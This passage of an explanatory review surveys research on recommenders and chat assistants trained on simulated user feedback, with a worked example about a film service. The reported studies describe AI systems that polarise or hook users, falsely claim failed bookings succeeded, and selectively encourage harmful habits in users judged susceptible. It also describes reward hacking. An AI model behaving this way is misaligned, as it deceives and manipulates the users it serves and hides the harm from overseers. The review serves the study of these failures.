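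They trained the policy with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing readers, the policy went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested the reader's politics with left-wing and centrist articles.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these readers seldom clicked on them.
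3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles to readers who were now more likely to click on them.

It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It followed the existing tastes of the centrist, whom the rule didn't affect. The same phases appeared with readers whose profiles were not part of training.

Showing opposing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the probability that a reader clicks on an article from their own side by 1.1. If the recommender first shows a strong-left reader seven right-wing articles, it gets only 0.7 clicks on average, but the probability of a click on a left-wing article rises from 40% to the 75% limit. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. Showing 30 left-wing articles would get only 12 clicks, because the probability would stay at 40%.

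A much simpler policy earned similar rewards by choosing the first ten articles at random and then keeping to the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender can do well without exploiting tampering. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about a third of the random articles came from the opposing side, and these also polarised readers.

They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which policy these rules favour, but weaker evidence that a large commercial recommender would find it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) built on an earlier version of this work by deliberately rewarding recommenders for manipulating simulated users. Sparr, too, says the thesis doesn't show this happening in practice.

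### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating a policy's effect on users before deployment. They train a neural network on records of the lists users saw and the items they chose. The network infers each user's changing preferences, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. It can then simulate the preferences and choices users would have under a new policy.

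To decide which preference changes are acceptable, Carroll and colleagues use two cautious reference points, the user's initial preferences and the "natural" preferences the user would develop with random recommendations. The penalised policy's score for each item it chooses is the sum of the item's values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

The method was tested on simulated users who followed hand-written rules. Their tastes shifted towards those the recommender seemed likely to satisfy, and some tastes raised engagement by making the users' choices more predictable. The table shows the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences.

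| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty produced the most engagement. It also pushed users' tastes towards a single region, where they chose items they would earlier have considered worthless. Training for immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect. The penalty kept tastes closer to the reference points but reduced engagement by 30%, which is more than the "slight" reduction that Carroll and colleagues describe. The gains in the last two columns show that the penalty had its intended effect, but they don't show that users were better off, because the penalised policy was trained on those same scores.

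These policies learned directly from the test users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained an unpenalised policy on users simulated by the neural network, the network predicted a combined score of 7.17, but the policy earned only 3.36 with the test users. The engagement prediction was almost exact (6.49 predicted, 6.40 actual). Nearly all the error was in the score under natural preferences, which the network predicted would be 1.48 but was −1.83. For the penalised policy, the combined prediction was close (15.15 predicted, 15.52 actual). The network ranked the two policies correctly, but it greatly overestimated the score of the one that changed users more.

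Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, study habits instead of opinions. Their simulated user is itself a learning program, which values each action as

Q = βQ_plan + (1 − β)Q_habit

Q_plan comes from thinking ahead and Q_habit from past rewards, so habit dominates when β is low. The user can pursue healthy activities, wait, or use social media. Short visits to social media may turn into long ones with bad after-effects.

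When the recommender only maximised engagement, most users for whom the content was largely addictive ended up overusing the platform, while those for whom most of it was not addictive gradually left. Livella and colleagues then added a second module that was rewarded when users avoided long sessions. Use became more balanced, but many users eventually left. When both modules learned from every interaction, addictive behaviour fell substantially, and the researchers report no loss of engagement. All the users were synthetic, and "addictive" refers to a pattern in the model rather than a diagnosis.

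### Assistants trained on simulated ratings

The simulated users in these experiments followed fixed equations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models as the users and trained chat assistants, not recommenders. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations became positive training examples and the bottom sixteenth became negative ones. The process then repeated with the updated assistant.

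The researchers tested conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, for instance, the tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Assistants learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking.

In another test, only 2% of users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The assistant learned to give such replies to those users and to behave appropriately with the rest. Average ratings would hardly reveal this, because if each of those 2% rated the assistant five points higher, the average across all users would rise by only 0.1.

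The assistant could also identify susceptible users from the conversation alone. When susceptible users and other users started with identical messages and profiles, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users in this test were susceptible, so a mistaken guess mattered less than it would in a population where few are.

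Two remedies had limited success:

- **Adding safety examples.** Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the assistant's results on general safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering the training data.** A second language model removed conversations that it judged harmful. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about success and instead learned to discourage users from booking.

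Williams and colleagues call this behaviour *feedback gaming*, because the assistant mostly exploits weaknesses in how users give ratings rather than changing what they value. The risky-decision task comes closest to user tampering, because the assistant could persuade a user to do something harmful, and the user then had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The researchers built that good experience into the simulation and acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

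In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a related effect when they trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Harmful content, such as false product claims or disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the 14% rise in deceptive marketing that they highlight was from 2.28% to 2.60% of sales pitches.

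People preferred that sales model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Simulated customers preferred them in 55.9%, so the gain in persuasiveness was almost the same for both groups. The human participants chose only which description made them more likely to buy, which doesn't show that they would have been happy with the product.

### A viewer with two tastes

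An invented example shows what a simulator can and can't reveal about influence. The film service adds a serial with cliffhangers. New viewers rate an ordinary film 6 and an episode of the serial 2. Watching one episode changes their tastes, and from then on they rate episodes 9 and films 3. Over five recommendations to a new viewer, showing only films earns 30 points, while showing only the serial earns 2 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 38.

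The table compares three simulators. The first has a fixed taste copied from new viewers. The second also has a fixed taste but uses the average rating in the logs, which is 7 for the serial because five out of seven of its ratings come from hooked viewers. The third updates its taste after each episode.

| Simulator | Policy learned | Simulated return | Real return if tastes don't change | Real return if tastes change | Value by new viewers' taste |
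|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, new viewers' ratings | Films | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed, average ratings | Serial | 35 | 10 | 38 | 10 |
| Updating | Serial | 38 | 10 | 38 | 10 |

Training with the first simulator doesn't reward a policy for changing anyone's taste. The simulator also can't show whether a policy would change taste, because its viewer would keep giving episodes a rating of 2 no matter how many it saw. SUBER's static users resemble this viewer.

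The second simulator shows that a policy trained on simulated viewers with fixed preferences can still change real viewers. No simulated viewer gets hooked, but the policy learns to show the serial, which hooks real viewers. Their ratings then total 38, slightly above the forecast of 35, so the launch would look like a success.

A simulator that updates the user lets the policy raise its score by changing that user, whether or not real users would change in the same way. A profile that updates from its own simulated ratings, as Lusifer's would, could make this possible by accident. If real viewers don't get hooked, this is ordinary reward hacking, and the real return falls from 30 to 10. If they do, the simulator's forecast is accurate, and the service has to decide whether it wants that result.

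A simulator that updates viewers' tastes allows a test that is impossible with real people. Developers can train one policy normally and another with every simulated viewer's taste frozen at the start. In the example, the first policy learns to show the serial and the second learns to show films. This difference meets Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering, but it establishes tampering only under the simulator's rules.

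A policy rewarded for matching recorded choices, as in VerRec, can't raise its reward during training by changing the user, because people have already made those choices. The problem can return when the service collects new logs from viewers whom an earlier policy hooked.

The best policy also depends on the number of recommendations. Over two recommendations, films earn 12 and the serial 11, but over three the serial leads by 20 to 18. A policy trained to look only two steps ahead would therefore leave viewers as they were. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for users who can switch permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the changed user eventually gives higher average rewards than any policy could earn without the change, influencing the user becomes optimal once the policy plans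 far enough ahead. But planning fewer steps ahead isn't always safer. Clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so only a policy that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

### Earlier or later preferences

If the serial really hooks viewers, new viewers and hooked viewers disagree about whether the service should show it. New viewers value five films at 30 and five episodes at 10, while hooked viewers value the films at 15 and the episodes at 45. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of settling such disagreements. The table applies them to this example, assuming that ordinary films leave tastes unchanged and that showing only films is equivalent to having no recommender.

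| Whose ratings count | Choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's taste at each moment | Serial | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The taste at the end | Serial | Ignores what people wanted earlier |
| The taste at the start | Films | Can lock people into old preferences |
| The taste they would have developed anyway | Films | Gives up on helping people improve on it |
| The taste at each moment, with no influence allowed | Films | May leave the recommender little it can do |
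| Only the next reaction | Films | Limits planning and still permits clickbait |
| One taste that the designer selects | Depends | The designer must justify the selection |
| Every possible taste, each of which must be no worse off | Films | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning normally follow the first rule, because each click or rating comes from the user as they are at that moment.

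Scoring the policy by the user's initial tastes has its own problems, though it seems the obvious protection against a policy that changes them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is welcome. If the serial were replaced with silent films, which a viewer dislikes at first and comes to love, the ratings could be identical, yet many people would be glad that the service had introduced them to the films. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that attaching a different story to the same mathematics can make the influence in their own examples seem welcome.

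The last rule in the table separates the serial from the comedy break when both are compared with the old thrillers-only recommender. A fresh viewer, who rates every thriller 8 and comedies 3, values the comedy break at 35 and three thrillers at 24. A tired viewer, who rates thrillers 4, values the comedy break at 19 and three thrillers at 12. Both prefer the comedy break to the three thrillers, whereas a new viewer objects to the serial.

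### How easily real users change

The researchers built influence into all of these simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule, and Williams and colleagues instructed language models to reward harmful replies. Carroll and colleagues say in their 2022 paper that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences. The experiments show that training can find a way to influence users where one exists, but not how often one exists with real people.

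Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small minority of users to be susceptible. This is reasonable for chat assistants, which learn a lot about each user from the conversation. It is less convincing for a recommender that receives only clicks, because the policy must also recognise those users and collect enough feedback from them. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than one or two steps did. Influence that takes weeks to increase the policy's reward may be even harder for current methods to learn.

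Simulated users may also exaggerate how far a conversation can sway someone. *PRISM-X* (2026) compares conversations that people and simulated users had with language models. Simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response to the model and grew more so, while people's sycophancy rose only gently. Simulated users were also more sycophantic than the models they talked to, whereas people remained less so. A policy trained on such users could learn to rely on more agreeableness than people show.

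*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using experiments on people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a language model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. Developers can use simulated users to estimate how often a model uses these tactics, but they need real people to measure changes in belief and behaviour.

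A recommender team would need a similar experiment, because it can't tell from ordinary logs whether a serial creates fans or attracts them. The film service could randomly give some new viewers several episodes and others only films, then offer both groups the same episode a month later. The first group will rate that episode much higher if the serial creates fans, but the two groups will give similar ratings if it only attracts people who already like serials. The service could safely run this test with cliffhangers, but it would be hard to justify deliberately exposing people to material that might make them more hostile or encourage them to gamble.
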